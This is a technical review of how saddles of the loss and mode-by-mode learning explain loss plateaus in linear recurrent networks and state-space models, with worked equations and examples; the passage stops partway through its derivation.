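# Saddle escape and mode-by-mode learning as explanations of loss plateaus in linear recurrent networks and state-space models

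## Linear recurrent networks, their training, and the terms of the dispute

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one input at a time, such as a word or a sample of sound. It carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next and updates it with each input. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. The loss often stays almost flat for many training steps, far above its final value, and then falls steeply. The flat stretch is called a plateau, and some runs have several, each at a lower loss than the one before.

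Loss plateaus occur even in networks without nonlinear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found long plateaus and rapid drops in networks that only multiply their input by a series of matrices, so the output is a linear function of the input. Recurrence can make the drops steeper. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, trained linear networks with a hidden state to keep a slowly fading running total of a noisy signal. These networks' learning curves were far sharper than the smooth S-shaped curves of linear networks without recurrence.

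There are two competing explanations. The first attributes plateaus in the loss to saddles, which are weight settings around which the slope of the loss almost vanishes and training is very slow. Once the weights move away from a saddle, the network quickly learns one component of the task, and training may then slow again near another saddle. Under this explanation, the long-run behaviour of the hidden state need not change in kind. The second explanation attributes jumps in the loss to changes in that behaviour, called bifurcations. As the weights change, the network can gain or lose an attractor (a resting state or cycle toward which its hidden state settles), or an existing attractor can become unstable. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) proved a link between bifurcations and loss gradients for one class of nonlinear recurrent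 networks.

Both explanations could be true of one network at the same time, but they imply different findings when a researcher examines it. If the number and type of attractors stay the same throughout a drop in the loss, no bifurcation caused that drop.

### The linear recurrence

A linear recurrent network has three weight matrices and two equations:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t.$$

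Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. The read-in matrix $B$ maps the input into the state, the recurrent matrix $A$ carries the old state forward, and the readout matrix $C$ turns the state into an output. An ordinary recurrent network also passes the right-hand side of the first equation through a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, but the linear network omits this step. Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) analyse the same network with different notation in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, and in their main case they score only the output at the last step.

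Starting from an empty state, the first three steps give $h_1 = Bx_1$, then $h_2 = ABx_1 + Bx_2$, then $h_3 = A^2Bx_1 + ABx_2 + Bx_3$. Each step multiplies everything already in the state by $A$ once more. In general

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} C A^{\,t-i} B\, x_i .$$

The output is a weighted sum of past inputs, where an input from $k$ steps ago has weight $CA^kB$. These weights make up the network's filter, which determines the output for any input sequence. Many different choices of $A$, $B$ and $C$ give the same filter. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) point out that any invertible change of coordinates for the hidden state leaves the filter unchanged if all three sets of weights are adjusted to match.

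Suppose the state is a single number, so that $A$ is also a number, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of an input remains after ten steps, and about 0.003% remains after a hundred. With $\lambda = 0.99$, 90% remains after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. At $\lambda = 1$, the stability boundary, an input doesn't fade, and at $\lambda = 1.1$ it grows to 2.6 times its size after ten steps.

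A larger matrix behaves like a set of such numbers, because almost every square matrix is diagonalisable (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*). In suitable coordinates, each component of the state evolves alone, multiplied at every step by its own eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. If eigenvalues are complex, a pair of components rotates while it shrinks or grows. The state stays bounded under bounded inputs if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1.

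Training a linear network can be complicated because the output, though linear in the inputs, is nonlinear in the weights. In the filter of the one-number network, an input $k$ steps old is multiplied by $c\lambda^k b$, a product of $k+2$ factors. The squared error is therefore a polynomial of high degree in $b$, $c$ and $\lambda$, which can have flat regions and cliffs.

### State-space layers

State-space models (SSMs) put this recurrence to practical use in a stack of layers. Within each layer, the state follows a linear update, nearly always with a diagonal $A$. Nonlinear operations between layers act on each position of the sequence separately, so the stack can compute nonlinear functions of a sequence even though each state update is linear.

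Orvieto and colleagues changed only the recurrent part of a six-layer architecture to test how much the nonlinearity inside the recurrence helps. On ListOps, a task from the Long Range Arena benchmark for long sequences, tanh layers reached 43.9% accuracy and linear layers reached 50.4%. On image classification with each image fed in as a sequence, tanh layers reached 69.9% and linear layers 72.2%. Their final layer, the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), parameterizes each eigenvalue as $\lambda_j = \exp(-\exp(\nu_j) + i\theta_j)$, where $\nu_j$ and $\theta_j$ are trained. Since $|\lambda_j|$ is below 1 for every finite $\nu_j$, gradient descent cannot push the layer across the stability boundary.

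S4, an earlier design, starts from a differential equation, $\dot h = \tilde A h + \tilde B x$, and uses a fixed rule to convert it into a similar recurrence with steps of length $\Delta$. Under the rule that several of its successors use, a component that decays as $e^{at}$ in continuous time, with $a < 0$, is multiplied by $e^{\Delta a}$ at each step. For $a = -1$, this factor is roughly 0.9 when $\Delta = 0.1$ and 0.99 when $\Delta = 0.01$. An eigenvalue with real part 0 in continuous time has magnitude 1 in discrete time, so the stability boundary is at 0 in papers that use the continuous form and at 1 in those that use the discrete form.

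S4 applies the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every position. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the step size and the matrices $B$ and $C$ depend on the current input, so that a layer can keep one token for a long time and drop the next at once. For its successor Mamba-2, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update as

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t < 1 .$$

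In this recurrence, the product of the $\alpha$'s since an input arrived replaces the power of $\lambda$ in the fixed recurrence. Because the inputs now set the coefficients, the outputs are no longer linear in the inputs, but for given inputs the update is still linear in the state. Mamba-3 adds a rotation that depends on the input. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), carrying the state forward in Mamba-2 changes its length but not its direction, while Mamba-3 can change both. With this rotation, Lahoti and colleagues report near-perfect results on arithmetic tasks where Mamba-2 does no better than guessing. Several large language models now combine Mamba-2 or similar layers with attention.

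### Gradient descent and its two clocks

Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights a small distance downhill. In a recurrent network, backpropagation through time computes this slope. It treats the network as a chain of copies of the update, one for each step, all with the same weights. It works backward from the output errors to the start of the chain and adds up each copy's contribution to the slope. In the one-number network, an error at step $t$ is multiplied by $\lambda^{t-i}$ when it reaches step $i$, so over long spans the signal vanishes if $\lambda$ is below 1 and explodes if it is above.

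As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the state becomes very sensitive to small changes in $\lambda$, even while the network is still stable. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, computed that for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the mean squared derivative of the state with respect to $\lambda$ is $(1+\lambda^2)/(1-\lambda^2)^3$. This is about 264 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 251,000 at $\lambda = 0.99$. The sensitivity grows because every time step uses the same $\lambda$, and a state with a long memory retains the effect of the change from many steps.

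Theorists usually simplify by letting the step size shrink to zero. Gradient descent then becomes gradient flow, a differential equation in which the weights, collected in $\theta$, slide continuously downhill:

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

For linear networks, Vastola and Rajan can write the gradients exactly, without working through backpropagation. Smékal, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models*, went further with a one-layer SSM whose state is a single number. They showed that when $A$ is held fixed and the read-in equals the readout, its training follows the same solvable equation as a two-layer linear network. They left the training of $A$, the part that holds the memory, as an open challenge.

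Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate $-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, so the gradient is always small during a plateau. The two camps disagree about why it is small and what ends the plateau.

In that equation, $s$ is training time and is unrelated to $t$, which counts steps along one input sequence. There are two dynamical systems, one nested in the other, and the terms "fixed point" and "saddle" apply to both.

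| | Hidden state | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | sequence time $t$ | training time $s$ |
| Rule of motion | $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ | $d\theta/ds = -\nabla L(\theta)$ |
| Held constant meanwhile | the weights | the training task |
| Where motion stops | a fixed point of the network | a point of zero gradient |
| A saddle | a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others | a point of zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions |

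### Fixed points, attractors, bifurcations and saddles

A fixed point is a state that the update returns unchanged. If the one-number network receives a constant input of 1, with $\lambda = 0.9$ and a read-in weight of 1, the state 10 is fixed, because $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$. It is also an attractor, because the state approaches 10 from any other starting value, with the distance shrinking by a tenth at every step.

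The nonlinear recurrence $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1})$, with no input, gives an example of a bifurcation. When $w$ is between 0 and 1, there is one attractor, at zero. When $w$ rises past 1, zero becomes unstable and two new attractors appear, one on each side of it. At $w = 2$ they are near $0.96$ and $-0.96$, and the network stays near whichever of the two it was last put in. This is a pitchfork bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) list it among five standard types in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, and observed one form of it in a small network during training. The two new attractors exist only because tanh flattens out and stops the growth of $h_t$, which doesn't happen in the linear recurrence.

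The saddle-node bifurcation is the type most likely to cause confusion. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) bases its model of sudden learning on the simplest example, $\dot\kappa = r + \kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the state and $r$ is a trainable weight. At $r = -1$ there are two fixed points, a stable one at $\kappa = -1$ and an unstable one at $\kappa = 1$. They move together as $r$ rises, merge at $r = 0$, and no longer exist when $r$ is positive. The "saddle" in the name is the unstable fixed point, which is a state of the network in sequence time.

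A saddle of the loss is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Take a network with read-in weight $a$ and readout weight $b$ that has to pass a single input through unchanged, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.490, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.510. Training from very small weights starts near this saddle. Saxe and colleagues point out that the loss of their deep linear networks has saddles but no local minima worse than the best solution, so a plateau there cannot be due to a poor local minimum.

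### Loss drops and loss spikes

"Jump" can mean a sudden fall or a sudden rise in the loss. Work on saddles is about the falls, which this report calls loss drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes loss curves that alternate between long plateaus and sharp drops when the starting weights are small. For the linear case, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a wait of order $\log(1/\rho)$ near each saddle, followed by a move that takes a time of order one. Here $\rho$ is the tiny size from which the next component grows.

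Eisenmann and colleagues describe a different event, loss jumps that could "severely impede the training process". They trace the idea to Kenji Doya, who noticed that even a single-unit network can cross a saddle-node bifurcation during training. When it does, the loss changes abruptly, and sometimes the network can no longer reach the target. If the loss rises sharply, the event is a loss spike. Yet Hazelden and Shea-Brown cite the same work for the claim that bifurcations can coincide with abrupt drops, and their own example is a drop near a pitchfork bifurcation. Dinc and colleagues also study drops, and note that instabilities such as exploding gradients often accompany them.

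The difference in sign affects what each kind of evidence can establish. Gradient flow cannot raise the loss where the loss is smooth, so a model solved under gradient flow cannot produce ordinary spikes. Those require finite steps that overshoot, gradients made noisy by small samples of data, or a break in the loss surface. Zucchet and Orvieto's figures suggest that overshooting could occur without a bifurcation, since a step that is harmless at an eigenvalue of 0.9 may be far too long at 0.99. A spike that coincides with a bifurcation does not explain why the loss was flat beforehand.

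## How a saddle of the loss produces a plateau

Saxe and colleagues found an exact solution for the training of a linear network with two layers of weights and no recurrence. It gives the length and loss of each plateau and the steepness of the drop that ends it. Because this network processes no sequences, we can use $t$ for training time here. We use $s$ for the strength of a mode.

### One equation for each mode

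The network turns an input $x$ into the output $W_2W_1x$. Under squared error, gradient flow depends on the training data only through two matrices: the correlations of the inputs with one another, and the correlations $\Sigma$ between outputs and inputs. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The input correlations then form an identity matrix, and $\Sigma$ holds everything there is to learn. Its singular value decomposition,

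$$\Sigma=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, q_\alpha r_\alpha^{\top},$$

splits the task into modes. Each mode links a pattern $r_\alpha$ in the input to a pattern $q_\alpha$ in the output, with strength $s_\alpha$. (In a recurrent network, a mode also extends over sequence time.)

Modes that share hidden units interfere with one another during training. To remove the interference, Saxe and colleagues start from aligned weights: $W_1$ sends each input pattern to its own direction in the hidden layer, and $W_2$ sends that direction to the matching output pattern. Gradient flow preserves this arrangement. Each mode then has only two weights, $a$ into the hidden layer and $b$ out of it, and adds $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$ to the loss. The weights follow

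$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The difference $a^2-b^2$ stays constant throughout, so training that starts from tiny weights keeps the two layers almost balanced. Setting $a=b$ leaves a single equation for the product $u=ab$, which is the strength the mode has reached in the network:

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

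The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error, and ordinary linear regression has it too. The factor $u$ comes from the layers. The gradient for $a$ contains $b$, and the gradient for $b$ contains $a$, so when both are tiny, both change slowly. The early growth is exponential, at rate $2s/\tau$, but a quantity that grows exponentially from one millionth has no visible effect on the loss for a long time. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

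$$u(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right),$$

where $u_0$ is the starting strength and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the mode reaches half of its target.

Real training starts from random weights, which are neither aligned nor exactly balanced. Saxe and colleagues trained a network from such weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features from a simulated branching tree, and its modes closely followed the predicted curves. A tanh network behaved similarly on the same task, though they expected this similarity to depend on the problem.

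### A task with three modes

Take a task with modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5, and set $\tau=1$. Before any learning, the loss is $\tfrac12(9+1+0.25)=5.125$. Learning the strongest mode brings it to 0.625, the middle one to 0.125, and the weakest to 0. The formula gives these times:

| Mode strength | Half-rise time, $u_0=0.001$ | Half-rise time, $u_0=0.000001$ | Time from 10% to 90% of the rise |
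|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 6.21 | 13.1 | 4.39 |

Reducing the starting strength $u_0$ a thousandfold adds $\ln(1000)/2s$ to each half-rise time, which roughly doubles it. The width of each rise, $\ln(81)/2s$, stays the same because it doesn't depend on $u_0$.

This difference determines whether the loss curve has true plateaus. With a starting strength of 0.001, the weakest mode reaches 10% of its target at about time 4.0, before the middle mode reaches 90% at about 4.6, so the loss falls past 0.125 without levelling off. With a starting strength of one millionth, the middle mode reaches 90% at 8.0 and the weakest doesn't reach 10% until 10.9. Between those times, the loss falls only from 0.13 to 0.10. The waits grow with the logarithm of $1/u_0$, so long plateaus require extremely small weights. $u_0$ would have to be near $10^{-19}$ for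 the middle mode's half-rise time to be ten times the width of its rise.

All three modes grow from the start of training, at different exponential rates. When the strongest mode reaches half its final value, at time 2.49, the middle mode has grown from $10^{-6}$ to about $1.4\times10^{-4}$. The middle mode grows independently of the strongest, so its half-rise time would still be 6.91 if the strongest mode were removed from the task. Under these assumptions, the modes are learned one after another only because their growth rates differ.

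### Zero weights and partly learned solutions

When the weights are very close to zero, the error is almost exactly $s$, and the equations for one mode reduce to $da/dt=sb$ and $db/dt=sa$ (with $\tau=1$). The sum $a+b$ then grows as $e^{st}$ while the difference $a-b$ shrinks as $e^{-st}$. The origin is therefore a saddle, which attracts the weights along one direction and repels them along another. The distance along the repelling direction starts tiny and takes a time of order $\ln(1/u_0)$ to become visible, and this delay is the first plateau.

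Partly learned solutions are saddles for the same reason. Suppose the network has learned the mode of strength 3 exactly and its weights for the other two modes are zero. The learned mode has no error, so its gradient is zero. The missing modes have errors, but each of their gradients has a zero weight as a factor, so it is also zero. Growing $a$ and $b$ together for a missing mode would lower the loss, while any change to the product $ab$ of the learned mode would raise it.

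With at least three hidden units, the network can learn any of eight combinations of the three modes, counting none. Learning all three is the full solution, and the other seven combinations are saddles. Training from small weights passes near only three of these saddles, where the network has learned no modes, the strongest mode, or the two strongest. A network that had learned only the two weaker modes would also be at a saddle, with a loss of 4.5, but this training doesn't pass near it. Theorists use the term "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" for a path that runs from one saddle to the next. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the hidden layer has only two units, training ends with the two strongest modes.

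### Strict saddles, degenerate saddles and depth

A saddle is strict if the loss curves downward along some direction, that is, if the matrix of second derivatives there has a negative eigenvalue. At the origin of the two-layer network, each mode contributes the eigenvalues $s$ and $-s$, so the origin is a strict saddle. According to *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021), all saddles of linear networks with one hidden layer are strict.

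A third layer changes this. One mode now contributes $\tfrac12(s-abc)^2$, and near zero the largest term that varies is $-s\,abc$, a product of three small numbers. All second derivatives vanish at the origin, and the saddle is degenerate. The loss still falls in some directions, but much more gradually at first. For a balanced mode in a network with $L$ weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues derived

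$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=L\,u^{\,2-2/L}\,(s-u).$$

If every layer starts with a weight of size $\varepsilon$, the first wait is about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/s$ for two layers and $1/\big((L-2)\,s\,\varepsilon^{L-2}\big)$ for $L>2$ layers, again with $\tau=1$. For $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is roughly 4.6 for two layers, 100 for three and 5,000 for four. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 raises the waits to roughly 6.9, 1,000 and 500,000.

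This delay comes from the number of small factors, and depth alone need not cause it. When Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, they started the whole product at 0.001 regardless of depth and tuned the learning rate for each network. Learning time levelled off as depth increased. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves a more general version for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. If the first $r$ layers start with weights of small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others with weights of ordinary scale, the time to leave the first saddle does not depend on $\varepsilon$ when $r=1$, grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when $r=2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ when $r$ is 3 or more. Total depth affects only the constants.

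Degenerate saddles also occur later in training. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a saddle to be degenerate. It also recovers an earlier result that every degenerate saddle is the best possible solution under some limit on the rank, the number of modes the network can combine. The solutions that training passes as it moves from saddle to saddle are of this kind.

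### What mathematicians have proved about the later saddles

The exact solution assumes aligned weights. Jacot, Ged and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021). They studied gradient flow from random starting weights multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, as $\alpha$ went to zero. They proved that the weights leave the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if each hidden layer had a single unit, and so come arbitrarily close to a saddle of rank one. The only condition on the task is that its strongest mode is not tied with another. The result holds with probability 1 for networks with up to three weight matrices. For deeper networks, they proved only that it holds with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the degenerate saddle.

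Jacot and colleagues conjectured that the flow then visits saddles of rising rank until it reaches a minimum. A four-layer network, trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, had three plateaus, as expected under the conjecture. But the proof does not extend past the second saddle. Random starting weights ensure that the flow leaves the origin in a typical direction, but nothing similar ensures that it approaches the next saddle in a typical direction. In deep networks, the second saddle also differs in shape from the origin, because the loss curves upward along the mode the network has already learned and is flat to many orders along the directions of escape. They suggest that adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve the first problem.

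*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves what path training takes from start to finish in a simpler network. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input coordinate by its own pair of weights and adds up the results, so it is linear regression with each coefficient written as a product of two numbers. The paper speeds up time by a factor of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ so that the waits stay finite as $\alpha$ shrinks. In that limit, the coefficients stay constant except at a finite number of jumps from saddle to saddle. The paper also gives an algorithm that computes every saddle and jump time from the data, even when the inputs are correlated.

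Their result shows that training can remove modes as well as add them. In one example with two correlated inputs, the coefficients start at $(0,0)$ and jump to $(0.2,0)$, then $(0,1.6)$, and then $(-0.2,2)$. The first coefficient returns to zero before reappearing with the opposite sign. Each plateau is still a saddle and the loss still falls at every jump, but the intermediate solutions can't be obtained by setting some of the final coefficients to zero.

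Three papers from 2026 extend these results. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* applies the analysis to deep diagonal networks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* proves a complete saddle-to-saddle path for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof requires the training inputs to be at right angles to one another, and each saddle adds one to the rank. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* derives stepwise learning from alternating slow and fast motion in a wider class of equations, some of which don't follow the saddle-to-saddle pattern. Stepwise learning alone therefore doesn't prove that training passed near saddles.

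### Other architectures and noisy training

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, looked for one mechanism behind stepwise learning in many kinds of network. They cover fully connected and convolutional networks with linear or ReLU units, networks with quadratic units, and linear self-attention, which is transformer attention without the softmax. A "unit" in their theory is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

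Zhang and colleagues rely on two facts, which they proved for deep networks as well as two-layer ones. First, a point of zero gradient in a narrow network remains one in a wider network, for instance if the additional unit has zero weights. Second, some weight settings make a wide network behave like a narrow one, and gradient flow cannot leave them. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. In their account, the weights leave a saddle during a plateau, and this saddle corresponds to a network of some effective width. During the drop, the weights travel close to a surface on which the network behaves as if it had one more unit, and this surface leads to the next saddle. Their argument that training takes this route is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks.

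The cause of the unequal growth depends on the architecture. In linear networks, modes grow at different rates because their singular values differ, as in the three-mode example. In linear self-attention, the output depends on products of weights within each head, so a head that starts slightly larger grows disproportionately faster. As expected from this difference, Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values then lay closer together, while adding hidden units to a linear network made little difference.

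Zhang and colleagues do not cover recurrent networks, but they mention them as a possible extension, citing the stepwise learning curves that Proca and colleagues observed. They also identify tanh networks as an exception, which matters because nonlinear recurrent networks commonly use tanh. A two-layer tanh network leaves the origin much as a linear one does, since tanh is almost linear near zero. But farther from zero, tanh bends, so no surface of effectively narrow networks leads to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues think two-layer tanh networks probably lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

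Deep ReLU networks seem to follow the pattern with a modification. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, along the fastest direction of escape from the origin, the largest singular value of the weights in layer $\ell$, counted from the input, exceeds every other by a factor of order at least $\ell^{1/4}$. Late layers therefore have approximately rank one along this direction, but early ones may not, and they constructed a dataset for which the first layer has rank two. What happens at later saddles in these networks is again a conjecture.

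A plateau followed by a drop does not always mean that the network has learned one mode. Rawal and DeWeese considered single-output networks with targets made of several nonlinear features. All the features left the first saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and the input correlations. A fully connected linear network with a single output also has no later steps, because one hidden unit can fit any target that the whole network can fit. Diagonal linear networks also have a single output but can have several plateaus, because each hidden unit receives only one input coordinate.

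This theory assumes gradient flow, but practitioners usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the data. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, compared the two in a six-layer linear network whose target had five modes. The sampling noise lengthened the plateaus in this experiment, but the network still passed the saddles in the same order, learning the strongest modes first. Assuming aligned and balanced weights, they also derived how strongly the noise acts on each mode. It peaks before the network has fully learned the mode and, if the training labels contain no errors, disappears afterwards.

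### Silent alignment

The loss is flat near a saddle, but the weights still change. In October 2026, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* separated the alignment of the weights with the task from the growth of the mode strengths, which the exact solution merges by starting from aligned weights. The second layer starts at zero and the first at a random orientation with a small scale $\rho$, so the network's patterns are initially unrelated to the task's. In a time that does not depend on $\rho$, the singular vectors of the network's map rotate toward those of the task. The mode strengths are still of order $\rho$, so the loss stays at its initial value. The strengths become large enough for the loss to begin falling only after a time of order $\ln(1/\rho)$.

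The network can learn the direction of its map while the map is still negligible, because direction does not depend on size. While the weights are tiny, each mode grows exponentially at its own rate, and the strongest soon dominates the map. The error in the direction of the leading $k$ modes shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2(\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1})t}$, where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_{k+1}$ are the strengths of the weakest mode in the group and the strongest outside it. In the three-mode example, the strongest mode would separate from the others at a rate of 4, and the middle one from the weakest at a rate of 1.

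A flat loss is therefore poor evidence that nothing in a network is changing. Finding out what happens during a plateau requires tracking the weights or the singular vectors. But the clean separation into two timescales may occur only in two-layer networks. The paper cites simulations by Atanasov and colleagues of deeper networks with one output, where alignment still came before growth but on a similar timescale. The analysis also requires whitened inputs, because with correlated inputs the order in which a network learns modes may depend on the path of training.

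### When the steps disappear

Large starting weights remove the plateaus. Without the assumption of balance, the equation for one mode is

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)\,(s-u).$$

If $a$ starts at 10 and $b$ at 0, with $\tau=1$ and $s=1$, then $b$ only has to move to about 0.1 to fit the mode, and $a$ barely changes. The factor $a^2+b^2$ stays near 100, so the error decays as $e^{-100t}$ from the start. This rate no longer depends on $s$, so the errors for modes of strength 3 and 0.5 with the same starting weights would decay equally fast. The network learns all modes together, and the loss falls in one smooth exponential. Theorists call this lazy learning, since the weights move little relative to their size. Learning from small weights, where the hidden layer reorganises to fit the task, is called rich or feature learning.

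Jacot and colleagues located the boundary between the lazy and saddle-to-saddle regimes in linear networks by setting the variance of the starting weights to $w^{-\gamma}$ and letting the hidden-layer width $w$ grow. In the lazy regime, where $\gamma$ is below 1, training starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle. In the saddle-to-saddle regime, where $\gamma$ is above 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from any solution, and wider networks have longer plateaus. When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, plateaus still occur but stay roughly the same length as width increases. The starting variance affects the result of training as well as its speed. On a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 with a fifth of its entries known, networks in the lazy regime predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero, while the test error of networks in the saddle-to-saddle regime approached zero.

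Plateaus can also occur without small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. The loss first fell exponentially, as in lazy learning, and then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. The networks started far from any saddle but close to a surface on which they behaved like narrower networks, and this surface later led them to saddles.

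Nearly equal modes also remove steps, because they rise at nearly the same time. When Zhang and colleagues made all the singular values of a linear network's task equal, only the first plateau remained, and the network then learned everything in one drop. According to the formula for half-rise times, two modes whose strengths differ by 10% have times one rise-width apart only if the starting strength is near $10^{-19}$. For a 1% difference, it has to be near $10^{-191}$, which corresponds to weights far too small to store in single precision.

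When a task has very many modes, many of them have nearly equal strengths, and the steps in the loss merge into a smooth curve. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* proves this by letting the number of modes grow in proportion to the size of the network before $\rho$ goes to zero. At time $t=c\,\ln(1/\rho)$, the network has learned every mode stronger than $1/(2c)$ and essentially nothing of the weaker ones, unless it runs out of hidden units first. As $c$ increases, this threshold falls continuously, and so does the loss. In simulations with 24 input dimensions, the loss approached a staircase as $\rho$ decreased. With 500 dimensions and $\rho=10^{-40}$, the loss curve was smooth, although the singular values of the network's map still appeared in order from strongest to weakest.

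## What a mode is in a linear recurrent network

In a feedforward linear network, a mode has a single strength. A recurrent network receives many inputs before producing an output, and the correct output may depend strongly on one input and weakly on another. Proca and colleagues therefore give each mode a strength for every position in the sequence. In their theory, training from small weights still begins near a saddle, but how long a mode stays there depends on both its strength and when its inputs arrive.

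### A task as a sequence of matrices

In the main case, the network reads $T$ inputs and produces one output after the last. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ holds the correlations between the target output and the input at position $i$. If the target is the sum of all the inputs, every $\Sigma_i$ is the identity matrix. If the target is a copy of the first input, $\Sigma_1$ is the identity and the others are zero.

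Three assumptions make the training tractable. First, the inputs are white, which here means whitened within each step and also uncorrelated from one step to another, so the matrices $\Sigma_i$ define the whole task. Second, all the matrices have the same singular vectors,

$$\Sigma_i=\sum_\alpha s_{\alpha,i}\,q_\alpha r_\alpha^{\top},$$

so mode $\alpha$ links the same input pattern $r_\alpha$ to the same output pattern $q_\alpha$ throughout the sequence, and only its strength $s_{\alpha,i}$ varies. Third, the starting weights are aligned with these patterns.

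Proca and colleagues defend each assumption. A Kalman filter can whiten correlated inputs. Singular vectors stay constant if the data come from another linear recurrent network whose weights are aligned in this way. Networks that start from small random weights tend to align early in training. The assumption of constant singular vectors is still strong. A task in which the target rotates every input a little further at each step violates it, because the output pattern paired with a given input pattern then changes with $i$.

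### Three weights for each mode

Under these assumptions, the network splits into separate triples of numbers, one triple per mode. The weight $a$ reads the input pattern into the state, $b$ carries the state forward one step, and $c$ reads it out. (In the two-layer network, $b$ was the outgoing weight. Here $c$ has that role.) An input at position $i$ passes through the recurrence $T-i$ times before the output, so the network gives it the weight $c\,b^{T-i}a$. Leaving out the index $\alpha$, each mode adds

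$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(s_i-c\,b^{T-i}a\right)^2$$

to the loss. Proca and colleagues call this the energy function. With $t$ again as training time and $\tau$ as the inverse of the learning rate, gradient flow gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}c\,b^{T-i}\left(s_i-c\,b^{T-i}a\right),$$

$$\tau\frac{db}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}(T-i)\,c\,b^{T-i-1}a\left(s_i-c\,b^{T-i}a\right),$$

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}b^{T-i}a\left(s_i-c\,b^{T-i}a\right).$$

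The bracket in all three equations is the remaining error at position $i$.

A triple can make this error zero at every position only if the strengths form a geometric sequence, $s_i=\delta\lambda^{T-i}$, in which case $b=\lambda$ and $ac=\delta$. A mode that one triple can learn perfectly therefore consists of a pair of patterns, a scale $\delta$ and a decay rate $\lambda$. Summing the inputs corresponds to $\lambda=1$. If the strengths fall towards the end of the sequence, $b$ is greater than 1.

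The equations for $a$ and $c$ have an exact solution when $b$ is fixed. For balanced weights, $a=c$, the product $u=ac$ follows

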